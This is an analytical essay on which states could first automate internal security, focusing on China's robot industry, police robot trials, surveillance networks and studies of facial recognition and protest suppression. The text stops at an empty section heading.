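# Which States Could Automate Internal Security First

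## What does it mean to automate internal security, and why would a ruler want it?

Internal security is a state's use or threat of force inside territory it controls. It includes policing, riot control, guarding, arrest and detention. States have always hired people to do this work, such as police officers, soldiers, prison guards and militiamen. Here, "enforcers" means all of these people. Automated enforcement is coercion in which machines do work that enforcers did. It ranges from a roadside camera that issues a speeding fine to an armed drone that picks its own target.

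Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. This old limit on power matters most in autocracies, where courts and elections do little to constrain rulers. A government that could put down a revolt with machines alone would no longer face this limit. No state can do that yet, though several have automated parts of internal security.

### Six tasks and four degrees of automation

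The work breaks down into watching, identifying, patrolling, dispersing crowds, arresting and detaining.

Machines already do much of the watching and identifying of people in states that have spent heavily on cameras. The best-known tool is live facial recognition, which matches faces in a live camera feed against a list of wanted people. The Signal (2023) describes how the Russian authorities first used facial recognition to find and detain people who had joined anti-government demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they used it to intercept protesters before they could demonstrate.

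Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations describes how patrolling has begun to change in Chinese cities in *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), the Spanish edition of an article in the *Journal of Democracy*. Officers increasingly sit in command centres and watch screens of data that an AI system has gathered and filtered. Human officers used to direct street units from that data, but large language models are now taking over this task. Robots support the police on the street, and Weber expects them to move on to detaining dissidents directly.

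Dispersing a crowd takes force, and machines mostly help by carrying equipment for people. Police have flown drones that drop tear gas, a less-lethal weapon (one meant to disperse or disable people without killing them), but an operator chooses where it falls. Arrests are harder to automate. Officers still have to catch a person who is trying to get away, hold him without killing him and put him in a vehicle, often with angry bystanders around. Guards still run prisons and lock people up, but some of the surveillance inside is being automated. The Insider reports that Chinese prisons are testing AI cameras that track detainees' emotional states.

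For any of these tasks, a machine's share of the work can be small or large. Four degrees cover the range.

| Degree | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| It watches | Records and searches images, movements and messages | Decide whom to act against, and act |
| It selects | Names the person or place to act against | Go there and act |
| It uses force by remote control | Carries a weapon or gas to the target | An operator decides and gives the command |
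| It uses force on its own | Picks the target and acts | Set the rules beforehand, maintain the machine |

Selection also happens in democracies. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) notes the recent scrutiny of tools under development to identify deportation targets for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Speeding fines fit the scheme less neatly. A camera selects the driver and imposes the penalty without an officer present, but most drivers pay because somebody would eventually come to collect if they didn't.

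The difference between remote control and autonomy matters a great deal to a ruler because a remote operator can still refuse to use force. Refusal is probably rarer among operators who fly drones over a crowd, since they are in no danger of injury and don't have to look anyone in the eye. Remote control also reduces the number of people whose consent the ruler needs. If one operator could handle twenty machines, and each machine did one officer's work, three hundred operators could replace six thousand officers, and a ruler can vet and pay three hundred people far more carefully. An autonomous machine removes the person who could refuse at the moment of force, though people still have to program and repair it.

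### Why rulers distrust their own enforcers

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* article that Gunitsky, a political scientist, wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. The article starts from an ordinary management problem. A dictator needs police officers, censors, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, but they have their own interests and he cannot see most of what they do, so they may shirk, steal, lie, leak or conspire. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent but cannot fully check how the agent performs it.

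The problem is worse with capable subordinates, because a general who wins wars is popular and commands good troops, which puts him in the best position to stage a coup. Dictators have usually responded by promoting the loyal over the talented. Gunitsky quotes Hannah Arendt's phrase for the people who rise in such a system, "crackpots and fools". States run this way govern badly and cope poorly with crises. Scholars of autocracy call this the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

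Armed subordinates, unlike clerks, can defect, which means refusing to carry out orders by deserting, doing nothing or changing sides. Doing nothing can be enough to bring down a ruler. Gunitsky and Schneier point out that the Praetorian Guard could replace the emperor Nero without killing him, by abandoning him for a rival. Rulers try to protect themselves through coup-proofing, meaning measures that keep the security forces from overthrowing them, such as setting up rival units or recruiting foreigners. Gunitsky calls foreign guards the oldest such measure and cites the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post on military technology and democracy, mentions a similar one, which is to draw the police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that some resentment exists from the start. Like promoting mediocrities, these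 measures make the security forces less effective, since rival units cooperate badly and outsiders know the country less well.

Several writers on advanced AI see this dependence as a protection for everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through society. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about the ruler's coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow a leader who dissatisfies them. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, quotes an argument based on conscience, that the humans who carry out orders "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".

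Relying on human security forces constrains a government in two ways. It cannot mistreat the forces, or the part of the population it recruits them from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or one officer at a time. Both constraints can work even if enforcers aren't kind, as long as some have relatives in the crowd or hope for a career under the next government. Where they have neither, because they belong to the ruler's sect or took part in his crimes, the constraint is already weak, so replacing them with machines would remove less of it.

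Both works conclude that an army and police force of drones and robots that obeyed one person would end a ruler's dependence on other people. Davidson and colleagues add that a new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him to power. They are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Their account of why rulers need people describes the present, but no police force yet owns the machines that would remove that need.

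### Two ways out: monitoring and substitution

Gunitsky and Schneier see two ways AI could free autocrats from the trade-off. Rulers could use it to monitor their subordinates more closely, or to replace them with machines. If either approach succeeded completely, a ruler could have capable servants without fearing them.

There is better evidence on monitoring. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes research on China by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University. Zhang observes that information alone does not prevent protest. Local police and grid workers, the neighbourhood staff who monitor households and mediate conflicts, have to act on it, and they often lack the motivation to take risks or the capacity for tedious work. Chinese cities have therefore built a second layer of surveillance to monitor the staff.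 Grid workers carry smartphones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to show that they are on patrol.

Zhang's team traced both layers through 51,611 government procurement contracts and found that protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that monitored their grid workers. The contracts record purchases rather than use, and cities that buy such systems may differ from others in ways that also affect protest. Grid workers knock on doors and file reports, so the finding is little evidence of whether a riot policeman under the same surveillance would fire on a crowd.

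Monitoring covers officials as well as street staff. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe them, and that AI is closing this gap by merging records once kept in separate systems. China's Zero Trust system did something similar. According to Gunitsky, it compared records across more than 150 government databases, and some 8,700 officials came under suspicion of embezzlement or nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored resisted, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019. Monitored subordinates stay in their posts, where they keep some power to obstruct the system.

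Substitution would take that power away, but the examples so far come from offices and studios. Gunitsky cites Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, who said that some of the network's anchors do not exist, and was pleased that they need no salary and will not get arrested. They also will not protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign soon after the invasion of Ukraine. The other cases are plans or estimates. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

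None of this replaces an enforcer. Police work is much harder to automate than newsreading because it is physical and people resist it, so monitoring is likely to come first. Zhang also finds monitoring cheaper and easier than mass surveillance of the population, and more acceptable to the public. Another drawback of replacing enforcers is that the ruler comes to depend on the engineers who maintain the machines.

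### The last-mile problem

In delivery and telecommunications, the "last mile" is the final stretch to each customer's door, often the most expensive part of the network. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) uses the phrase for the gap between identifying an opponent by machine and physically stopping that person. Lian, a research fellow at Harvard University, writes that "seeing is not enforcing". AI has given autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to coerce opponents, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. He expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways.

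Better selection does not close the gap, and it can widen it. Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a tradeoff in any system that rates people by risk. A low threshold catches more real challengers but also more innocent people, which provokes a backlash, while a high threshold spares more of the innocent but misses genuine threats. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 1,000 organisers, and a system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and officers would have to follow up each one with a visit, an interview or an arrest. A stricter setting that flags 60% of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else would cut the list to about 10,600 names but miss 400 organisers.

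Monitoring answers part of Lian's objection, because it exposes the officer who stays in his car. But it works by threatening punishment, which other enforcers must carry out. A policeman who refuses an order alone can expect his colleagues to arrest him, but if a whole regiment refuses, the ruler may have nobody to send against it, even if monitoring reveals the refusal within seconds.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of opposition. Machine identification suits the Russian arrests that The Signal described, because the authorities detain people one at a time, before a crowd forms, and each arrest takes only a few officers. A mass uprising removes that advantage, because recognising fifty thousand faces in a square does not clear it. China's protests of November 2022 against pandemic restrictions broke out in cities with many police cameras. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026),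 in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, dispute the common assumption that AI favours autocracies over democracies.

Machines that used force themselves would close the gap in the narrow sense, but readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether they would give a ruler control. The post suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that mass protest may become easy to ignore. One critic replied that no number of robots can secure even a mine against a hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or displace the inhabitants, because a modern economy depends on people's cooperation. The other side answered that a ruler would need less cooperation as robots took over production too. The forum debate offered no data, but it did show that the answer depends on how much a ruler still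 needs from the people he represses and how many of them he is prepared to kill.

### What "first" can mean

A state could be first in three senses, and different states may win each.

"First" could mean the first state to deploy machines in internal security. This is the easiest sense to observe, through contracts, patrols and official footage, but the least informative, because a government can buy a thousand robots and keep every policeman. The Chinese officers who moved to command centres, for example, took on different work but stayed on the payroll.

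A state could be the first to replace a large share of its enforcers. The evidence would be that the number of police and guards fell while the same work got done. A small country could reach this point with far fewer machines than a large one, and a country short of recruits might reach it without anyone planning to make the police more obedient.

The first state to automate internal security could also mean the first one able to put down a mass uprising without human enforcers. Rulers who fear that their enforcers will defect care most about this ability, and nobody can observe it until an uprising happens. A ruler might have it for years before anyone saw it, particularly if people stayed at home because they believed he had it.

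Six factors help in comparing states. The first is industry, because a country that can't build its own drones, robots, cameras and chips depends on a foreign supplier who can cut it off. The second is money, which limits how many machines the country can buy and, just as important, how long it can keep them running. The third is the size and kind of the force to be replaced, since replacing fifty thousand city policemen is a smaller task than replacing a million men spread over mountains and villages. The fourth is the surveillance network, which machines need to identify and locate the people they are sent to stop. The fifth is law, which can forbid or slow the use of force by machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that American judges weigh the danger of letting AI systems monopolise force, and the weaker case for self-defence when the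 officer is a robot. The sixth is motive, which is stronger for a ruler who fears his own generals or cannot fill his police academies than for one whose officers have always obeyed.

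## Can China's factories and camera networks supply machine police?

China leads other states in two of the six factors, industry and surveillance. Its companies build most of the world's drones, robot dogs and humanoid robots, and its police already find people through cameras, identity records and phone data. Since 2025, several Chinese cities have put police robots on the street. The robots watch, give directions and reprimand people, but none of them uses force. China could probably supply thousands of patrol machines today, but no Chinese company or police force has shown a machine that can arrest someone without human officers.

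### What the factories produce

Nearly all humanoid robots come from China. Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Chinese companies made 95% of them, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. The two shares are easy to confuse, and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents the lower one as the share that China shipped.

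Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. Estimates for the same six months in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, with the highest coming from a Chinese industry alliance. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the Chinese share slightly higher than IDC does, but by either figure foreign makers have almost none of the market. According to IDC, the average price fell within a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000. At that price, ten thousand humanoids would cost about $300 million before maintenance, which China can easily afford.

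Robot dogs suit patrol work better, since they cost less and keep their footing on stairs and rough ground. Counterpoint Research counted 35,000 four-legged robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, against 46,000 in all of 2025, according to Peng's *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Chinese companies hold nearly 90% of this market, and Unitree alone holds 37%. Many of the dogs are used for entertainment or teaching, but 40% of those shipped in the first half were industrial-grade (Yicai Global, *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half*). The Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics has cut the price of one model for industrial parks and security patrols to about 100,000 yuan (some $15,000), according to People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026).

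China has led in drones for longer. Chinese companies account for more than 70% of the world's consumer drones, according to Peng. yam News' *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026) puts their share of civil and commercial drones above 80% and reports that China exported over 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026. The export count comes from Chinese customs, but the 80% figure is less reliable because yam News took it from a Chinese newspaper's summary of a Russian website.

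Industrial robots are mostly fixed arms that weld and assemble, so they are unsuited to policing, but the companies that supply them also support the makers of walking machines. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 195,000 of them, about five times the number that all suppliers together installed in the United States (nearly 38,500, according to Li's *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, 2026). Factory arms and humanoids both need motors, gear reducers and sensors. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the state newspaper Global Times (in a report republished by People's Daily Online) that a Chinese firm in need of a particular motor finds a supplier nearby and improves the part with it, while a lone company elsewhere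 has to solve everything itself.

On 9 June 2026 China's industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies set a goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) lists manufacturing, logistics, retail and healthcare as the sectors for testing, but not policing. The goal is just over half the roughly 19,000 humanoids that Chinese customers bought in six months, but IDC found that about 69% of shipments worldwide went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. If the same share held in China, only about 6,000 of the 19,000 went to anything closer to ordinary work.

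### Skill is scarcer than hardware

In April 2026 Reuters visited a training centre in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, where more than 100 humanoid robots stand in rows (Reuters, 2026, *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*). A dozen trainers wear headsets that show them the robots' point of view, and use handheld controllers to steer the robots' arms through tasks such as sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. The movements become training data for software that is supposed to run the robots without a person. An experienced trainer gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice may get one in 300.

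Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese humanoids have excellent hardware but lack the intelligence for general work, and that the robots struggle most when a situation departs from their programmed routine. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, complained of "dancing disguised as working". This weakness matters more in policing than in a factory, because police have to handle people who resist, for example by pulling away from handcuffs.

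The Liuzhou figures are also the best available evidence of how well humanoids use their hands, since the trainers mostly teach them to grasp and move things. Humanoids are also limited by their strength. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the state aircraft maker AVIC showed one it is developing to load missiles onto planes. According to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), it weighs 80 kilograms, handles loads of up to 15 kilograms and jogs at three kilometres an hour, which is slower than most people walk. Other humanoids are much faster, and some have run half marathons, but an arrest takes speed, strength and a careful grip all at once.

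Batteries look like a smaller obstacle. Short running times mean each post needs more robots, but a city can rotate them or let them recharge themselves. UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, has built a humanoid called the Walker S2 that changes its own battery.

Peng identifies high-precision core parts and some specialised chips as weak points in the supply chain for robot dogs. Shortages of either could create vendor dependence, meaning reliance on a foreign supplier who can withdraw parts, software or updates. China is less exposed to this than any state that buys whole robots abroad, but any robot it builds around an imported chip still cannot work without that chip.

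Robots have become more reliable outdoors, but the evidence comes mostly from manufacturers. SUPCON Information, the company behind Hangzhou's traffic robots, says they recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy, but concedes that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures still affect their cameras and radar. An error rate of up to one in twenty is tolerable when a robot only asks a cyclist to put on a helmet, but a machine that fired nets at people would need to be far more accurate.

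### What the police have put on the street

Chengdu, a city in south-western China, began testing five police robots on 16 June 2025, ahead of an international sports event. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2025) describes four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots patrolling Tianfu Square, where up to 100,000 people pass each day. They work in pairs beside human officers, in shifts of two to three hours, and send video and alerts to command centres so that nearby officers can respond. A city police official said they were also useful for carrying up to 20 kilograms of gear. Xinhua called this an official deployment but, in the same report, described it as trials to improve the software.

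Hangzhou, in eastern China, went further on 1 May 2026, when its traffic police deployed 15 robots around the West Lake tourist area and the main shopping districts. Each robot is 1.88 metres tall, rolls on four wheels and is dressed like a Hangzhou traffic officer. It makes the standard arm signals in time with the traffic lights, uses a large language model to answer questions, and tells riders when they have crossed the stop line or forgotten a helmet. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot stores the evidence and sends it to a police early-warning centre, according to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). It therefore selects offenders as well as watching them, though only for minor traffic offences.

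*China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a traffic robot with no gun and no power of arrest. The robot moves between set positions without remote control from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., while traffic police monitor and dispatch it from a central platform. It is autonomous in the sense used here because it moves and issues warnings by itself, but this is far from using force autonomously.

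By late June the 15 robots had logged 647.7 hours between them over eight weeks, or roughly 45 minutes a day each, although the squad was officially on duty at busy crossings. They had issued just over 25,000 warnings. SUPCON told Reuters that the total had passed 170,000 by 20 August. If the robots kept issuing warnings at the same hourly rate, each must have worked about five hours a day over the summer. Either the police came to use them much more, or the company's total is too high. SUPCON also says that helmetless riding and stop-line offences fell by more than 40%, but Reuters could not verify its figures and the Hangzhou police did not answer questions.

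Other cities are copying the idea. SUPCON counted nearly 50 such robots in about eight cities in August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. AiMOGA, a robotics company backed by the carmaker Chery, told the Global Times that its traffic robots were on duty in 31 cities across seven provinces, but did not say how many there were. Even 200 robots would be about 1% of the humanoids that Chinese customers bought in the first half of 2026. Factories could therefore supply many more police robots, and the number in use is limited instead by how much police work they can do, and perhaps by how much of it the Party wants them to do.

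Less is known about the robots on the border with Vietnam. UBTech won a $37 million contract to supply Walker S2 humanoids to a crossing at Fangchenggang, in Guangxi. According to IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*, some would guide queues, direct vehicles, patrol waiting areas and alert officers when a crowd needed attention. Others would check container numbers and seals or inspect metal works. Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych*, a Polish article from July, that the robots have started work, but no Chinese border authority has published results. UBTech also supplied the robots for the Liuzhou training centre, which is in Guangxi too, under an $18 million tender from the regional government, so the region may be supporting an industry as much as equipping a border post.

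Shenzhen publicised its robots heavily as it prepared for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of November 2026. The caption of a People's Daily Online video, *Robots serve, patrol streets in S China's Shenzhen* (2026), mentions robots that patrol streets and others that clean them and serve food. The video doesn't identify a police unit or manufacturer, or give the number of machines. Meanwhile, the city's drone deliveries stopped and its driverless taxis ran a reduced service, according to an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, *The driverless taxis, robots and tech companies in APEC host city Shenzhen* (2026), which gives no reason for the restrictions. The simplest explanation is that officials protecting more than a dozen heads of government wanted fewer machines moving about. If so, they trusted autonomous machines less when the stakes were higher.

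Machines that use force have appeared only at exhibitions. At the Beijing conference in August, the company NEXWISE showed a robot dog that fires a net over a person from five to ten metres away. One version can fire twice in a row. In the company's description of an operation, the dog identifies the target, somebody fires the launcher by remote control, and security staff deal with the person in the net. Such a device might help two officers arrest a man with a knife, but it would do little against a crowd, because people could walk past it once it had fired both nets.

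The evidence that humanoids for riot control appeared at the same event is weaker. It comes from OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, a machine-written summary that names no model and mixes several unrelated stories, including one about a robot shop assistant. The police-equipment fair hosted in September by an institute of the Ministry of Public Security had more practical exhibits. In *GT on the spot*, Zhao (2026) saw drones that take off and land by themselves and stream video of crowds to a command centre, and a remotely operated robot that retrieves explosives.

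| Machines | Highest degree of automation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chengdu patrol robots, June 2025 | Watch | Trial beside human officers |
| Hangzhou traffic robots, since May 2026 | Select, for minor traffic offences | In operational use as a pilot |
| Fangchenggang border robots | Watch, according to the plan | Contract signed, start of work poorly confirmed |
| Shenzhen street robots, November 2026 | Watch, at most | Publicity |
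| Self-launching police drones, September 2026 | Watch | Exhibit |
| Net-firing robot dog, August 2026 | Use force by remote control | Demonstration |

### What a robot adds to the camera network

Chinese police could find people long before they had robots. Two national programmes, Skynet in the cities and Sharp Eyes in smaller towns and villages, connect street cameras to police platforms. The Ministry of Public Security holds the photograph and number on every citizen's identity card, and people need the card to take a train, check into a hotel or buy a SIM card. Since December 2019 phone companies have also had to scan the face of anyone who registers a new number. Police can therefore identify someone from a face on camera, look up their phone number and locate the phone.

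Command software turns these records into orders for officers. The best-documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the western region where China has interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from this system in 2019 and found that the platform combined many kinds of personal data, flagged people as suspicious and prompted officers to investigate them. Other regions probably have less unified systems, because local governments have resisted merging databases. In the command centres that Weber described, large language models have themselves begun to direct street units.

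The new robots join this chain in the role of a patrol officer. The Chengdu machines send in images and help officers respond to alerts, and police can dispatch SUPCON's robots from a screen. In principle, a command centre could send a robot to a person whose face a fixed camera had just recognised and have it follow them until officers arrived. None of the published accounts describes a Chinese city doing this.

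The robot adds fairly little as a sensor in a city that already has cameras on most main streets, but it has the advantage of being able to move. At the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026, a walking model joined patrols at four points around a stadium, on a course with 36,000 runners. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang Weilan, 2026) reports that its maker, DEEP Robotics, told the Global Times the robot could walk between posts and cover places that fixed cameras miss. Drones do the same job faster and from a better angle, but they cannot stay up for long and people cannot ask them for directions.

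The robot's spoken warnings may matter more than its cameras. It can warn a rider without a helmet while he is still at the crossing, whereas a camera records him for a later fine. Cao Hui of SUPCON says the aim is to give riders a timely reminder instead of punishing them afterwards. Part of the effect may come from novelty, and it could fade once riders learn that the robot cannot stop them. The link to the early-warning centre is meant to prevent that, because a rider who ignores three reminders may have to deal with the police.

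Political policing depends even more on those officers. A robot in a square can tell protesters to go home and record the ones who stay, but pole-mounted cameras and loudspeakers can already do both. This is Lian's last-mile problem, and Chinese industry has so far solved only the part about getting a machine to the scene. The net-firing dog comes closest to physical restraint, but its manufacturer still leaves the final step to people. Self-launching drones would help a commander get riot police to the right street sooner, making the same number of officers more effective, but the commander would still need them.

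For now, the machines change what officers do more than how many officers a city needs. Chen Sanchuan, deputy head of a Hangzhou traffic squadron that works beside one of the robots, told People's Daily that it takes over routine work so his officers can concentrate on accidents and emergencies.

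## Would the Chinese Communist Party want machines in place of its police?

The Party has strong reasons to buy machines that help its police and weaker reasons to buy machines that replace them. China has few regular officers for its population, and many of the local governments that pay them are short of money. But the Party finds and deters opponents mainly through millions of people, most of them unpaid, who know their neighbours. Machines would be most useful to the Party in a mass uprising, when soldiers and police might refuse to fire.

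### The people machines would replace

China has about 2 million uniformed police, according to the political scientist Minxin Pei in *The Sentinel State* (Kuo, 2024), an interview about his book of the same name. *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds* (Chen) reports a figure of 1.8 million from researchers at China's top police academy. That is twice the American total, but China has about four times as many people, so it has roughly half as many officers per resident. The force grew from 1.6 million in 2002 to 2 million in 2011, according to written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), and by Pei's figure it has barely grown since.

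The political police are few as well. Pei estimates that the Ministry of Public Security's domestic security bureau has about 100,000 agents. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers, and the same number relative to population would give China 8.4 million. For riots and emergencies, the Party has the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that StrategyPage's *Paramilitary* puts at 660,000. That figure is doubtful, since the same article counts only 1.4 million local police.

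Auxiliary police help regular officers but have less training and fewer powers. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) estimates that Xinjiang alone, with under 2% of China's people, has up to 70,000 auxiliaries. Grid attendants rank below them. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei explains that a grid covers roughly 1,000 people and that an attendant patrols it and reports on safety, traffic, sanitation and unrest. One attendant per grid would make about 1.4 million nationwide.

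Informants outnumber everyone else in China's internal security system. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei estimated that there are 9.8 to 15.4 million of them, or 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, not counting the specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves. Only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and other perceived enemies. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society and where trouble might be developing.

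China's central government spent 243.8 billion yuan on public security in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance (2026), and Report.az's *China sharply increases military spending* puts the 2026 budget at 258.3 billion yuan ($37.4 billion), up 5.9%. Pei estimates that local governments account for about 85% of domestic security spending, which would bring the 2025 total to around 1.6 trillion yuan, not far below the 1.78 trillion that the central government spent on defence. This total is rough, and it is hard to check because, as CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* points out, the official budget reports itemise public security only at the central level.

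### Pei's case for labour over technology

Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation, which cameras and databases supplement. He starts with 1989, when the Party crushed the Tiananmen protests with troops and badly damaged its reputation. It then spent three decades learning to stop challenges before they grew, which Pei calls preventive repression. This requires knowing who might cause trouble and checking on them regularly. Two national watch lists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population.

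Local officials and informants do most of that checking in person, verifying where the people on the lists are. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, a local authority may assign five people to watch one target. Party committees at every level of the state divide the work among police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. Pei considers the technology fairly easy to defeat by wearing a hat and mask or wrapping a phone in foil, whereas a target cannot know which colleague is an informant.

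Pei built this account from local yearbooks and police gazetteers, which describe the human side of the system in some detail. The technical side is classified, and Pei says outsiders know little about how it works. His sources may therefore overstate how much the system relies on people. Still, they show which jobs a machine could take. A robot or camera outside a dissident's door could do much of what the five watchers do, but it could not replace a taxi driver who reports what his passengers say.

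Pei also thinks the system works while the number of people to watch is small, but could be overwhelmed if an economic slump pushed another 1% of the population into protest. Machines might help with this, because a government can buy cameras faster than it can recruit reliable watchers.

### What facial recognition did to protest

The best evidence that the technology adds something is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), in which four economists studied facial recognition in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. Among nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

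Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as a changing local economy, might have caused both, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain and visibility affect whether people in a prefecture protest too, but the weather gives police no other reason to buy software. The estimated effect was larger in this test, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

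It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore compared how much weather conducive to protest raised unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. In their main estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average existing stock of police AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture whose stock was one standard deviation above the average. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect better-run local governments.

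The cut of one quarter is borderline significant in the simplest version of the test and firmer once the economists adjust for population. Police forces that bought AI may have changed their tactics at the same time. Even so, the finding fits poorly with a strong reading of Pei, because the software made a difference even though the informants were there all along.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the closest known evidence of machines replacing police in China. But it only covers hiring, and a force that hires more slowly may still be as large as before.

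Carrozza and colleagues note that the China Dissent Monitor, which records public protests, has counted more incidents even as digital control has deepened. Surveillance could still be preventing some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Facial recognition works well when police already know whom they are looking for. Finding unknown opponents in a whole population is much harder. Public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian call the tradeoff between false alarms and missed threats "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". The tradeoff gets worse as real threats get rarer.

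In a city of a million people, ten of whom are planning an uprising, a system that classifies 99% of people correctly would flag nearly all of the ten, but also 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right. At the national ratio of police to residents, the city would have about 1,400 officers, so each would have about seven innocent people to investigate. For even half of the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000, an error rate a thousand times lower.

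Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the dilemma to survive better AI because real threats will stay rare, people will change their behaviour once they learn what triggers a flag, and local officials will keep adjusting the data to please their superiors. Governments then tighten the settings until people are angry and loosen them abruptly, a cycle the two call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's pandemic health code, an app that decided who could travel. It wrongly confined people to quarantine, and in Henan province in 2022 local officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Nationwide protests against pandemic controls followed in November, and Beijing dropped most of the rules in December.

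The arithmetic is correct, but it overstates the problem for the Chinese police, who rarely rely on a single test. If a second check were independent of the first and just as accurate, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. In practice the two checks would share many errors, because both would draw on the same records. More importantly, the police spend much of their effort on people already on Pei's watch lists, whom they need to locate rather than identify. Robots that made house calls would make false alarms easier to follow up, but the families they visited by mistake would be no less angry.

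### A tenfold gain in patrols

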